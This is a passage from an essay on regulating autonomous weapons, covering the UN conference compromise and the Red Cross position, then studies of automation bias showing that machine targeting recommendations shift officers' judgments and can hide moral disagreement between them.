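The conference's compromise gives the experts two years to recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. Such a ban would not cover a decision-support system whose user approves every strike after a few seconds, unless the treaty also defined what counts as a human decision.

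### What this does to the claim that the difficulty is human

In one respect, these findings support the claim that the difficulty lies in people. Nobody forced Holbrook's participants to believe a robot that answered at random, and if Kahn and her colleagues are right about Lavender, commanders decided how much doubt to accept. The better results at West Point suggest that training might help, as one would expect if the weakness lies in people.

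But machines can also change how people judge, which is missing from the argument that the difficulty is human because people choose a standard and a machine then applies it. Holbrook's participants identified 72% of the targets correctly until the robot disagreed with them, and 54% afterwards, though their values were the same. So an army can't learn how well its officers will judge, or how safe its software is, by testing the two separately. If the combination fails, dismissing the officer may achieve little, because her replacement will have the same software and the same ninety seconds.

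Machine recommendations may also hide moral disagreement between officers. Of the two colonels at the bridge, one would accept at most two civilian deaths and the other three. If each separately received a proposal that read "three expected deaths, within limits, strike recommended", the stricter colonel might approve it, just as some of the cadets and officers in *Split-Second Decisions* followed morally questionable recommendations. The army would then record that both colonels agreed, although nobody had persuaded the stricter one that a day's delay to the enemy was worth three lives. To find out whether its officers agree, the army would have to ask them for their limits before showing them the recommendation.
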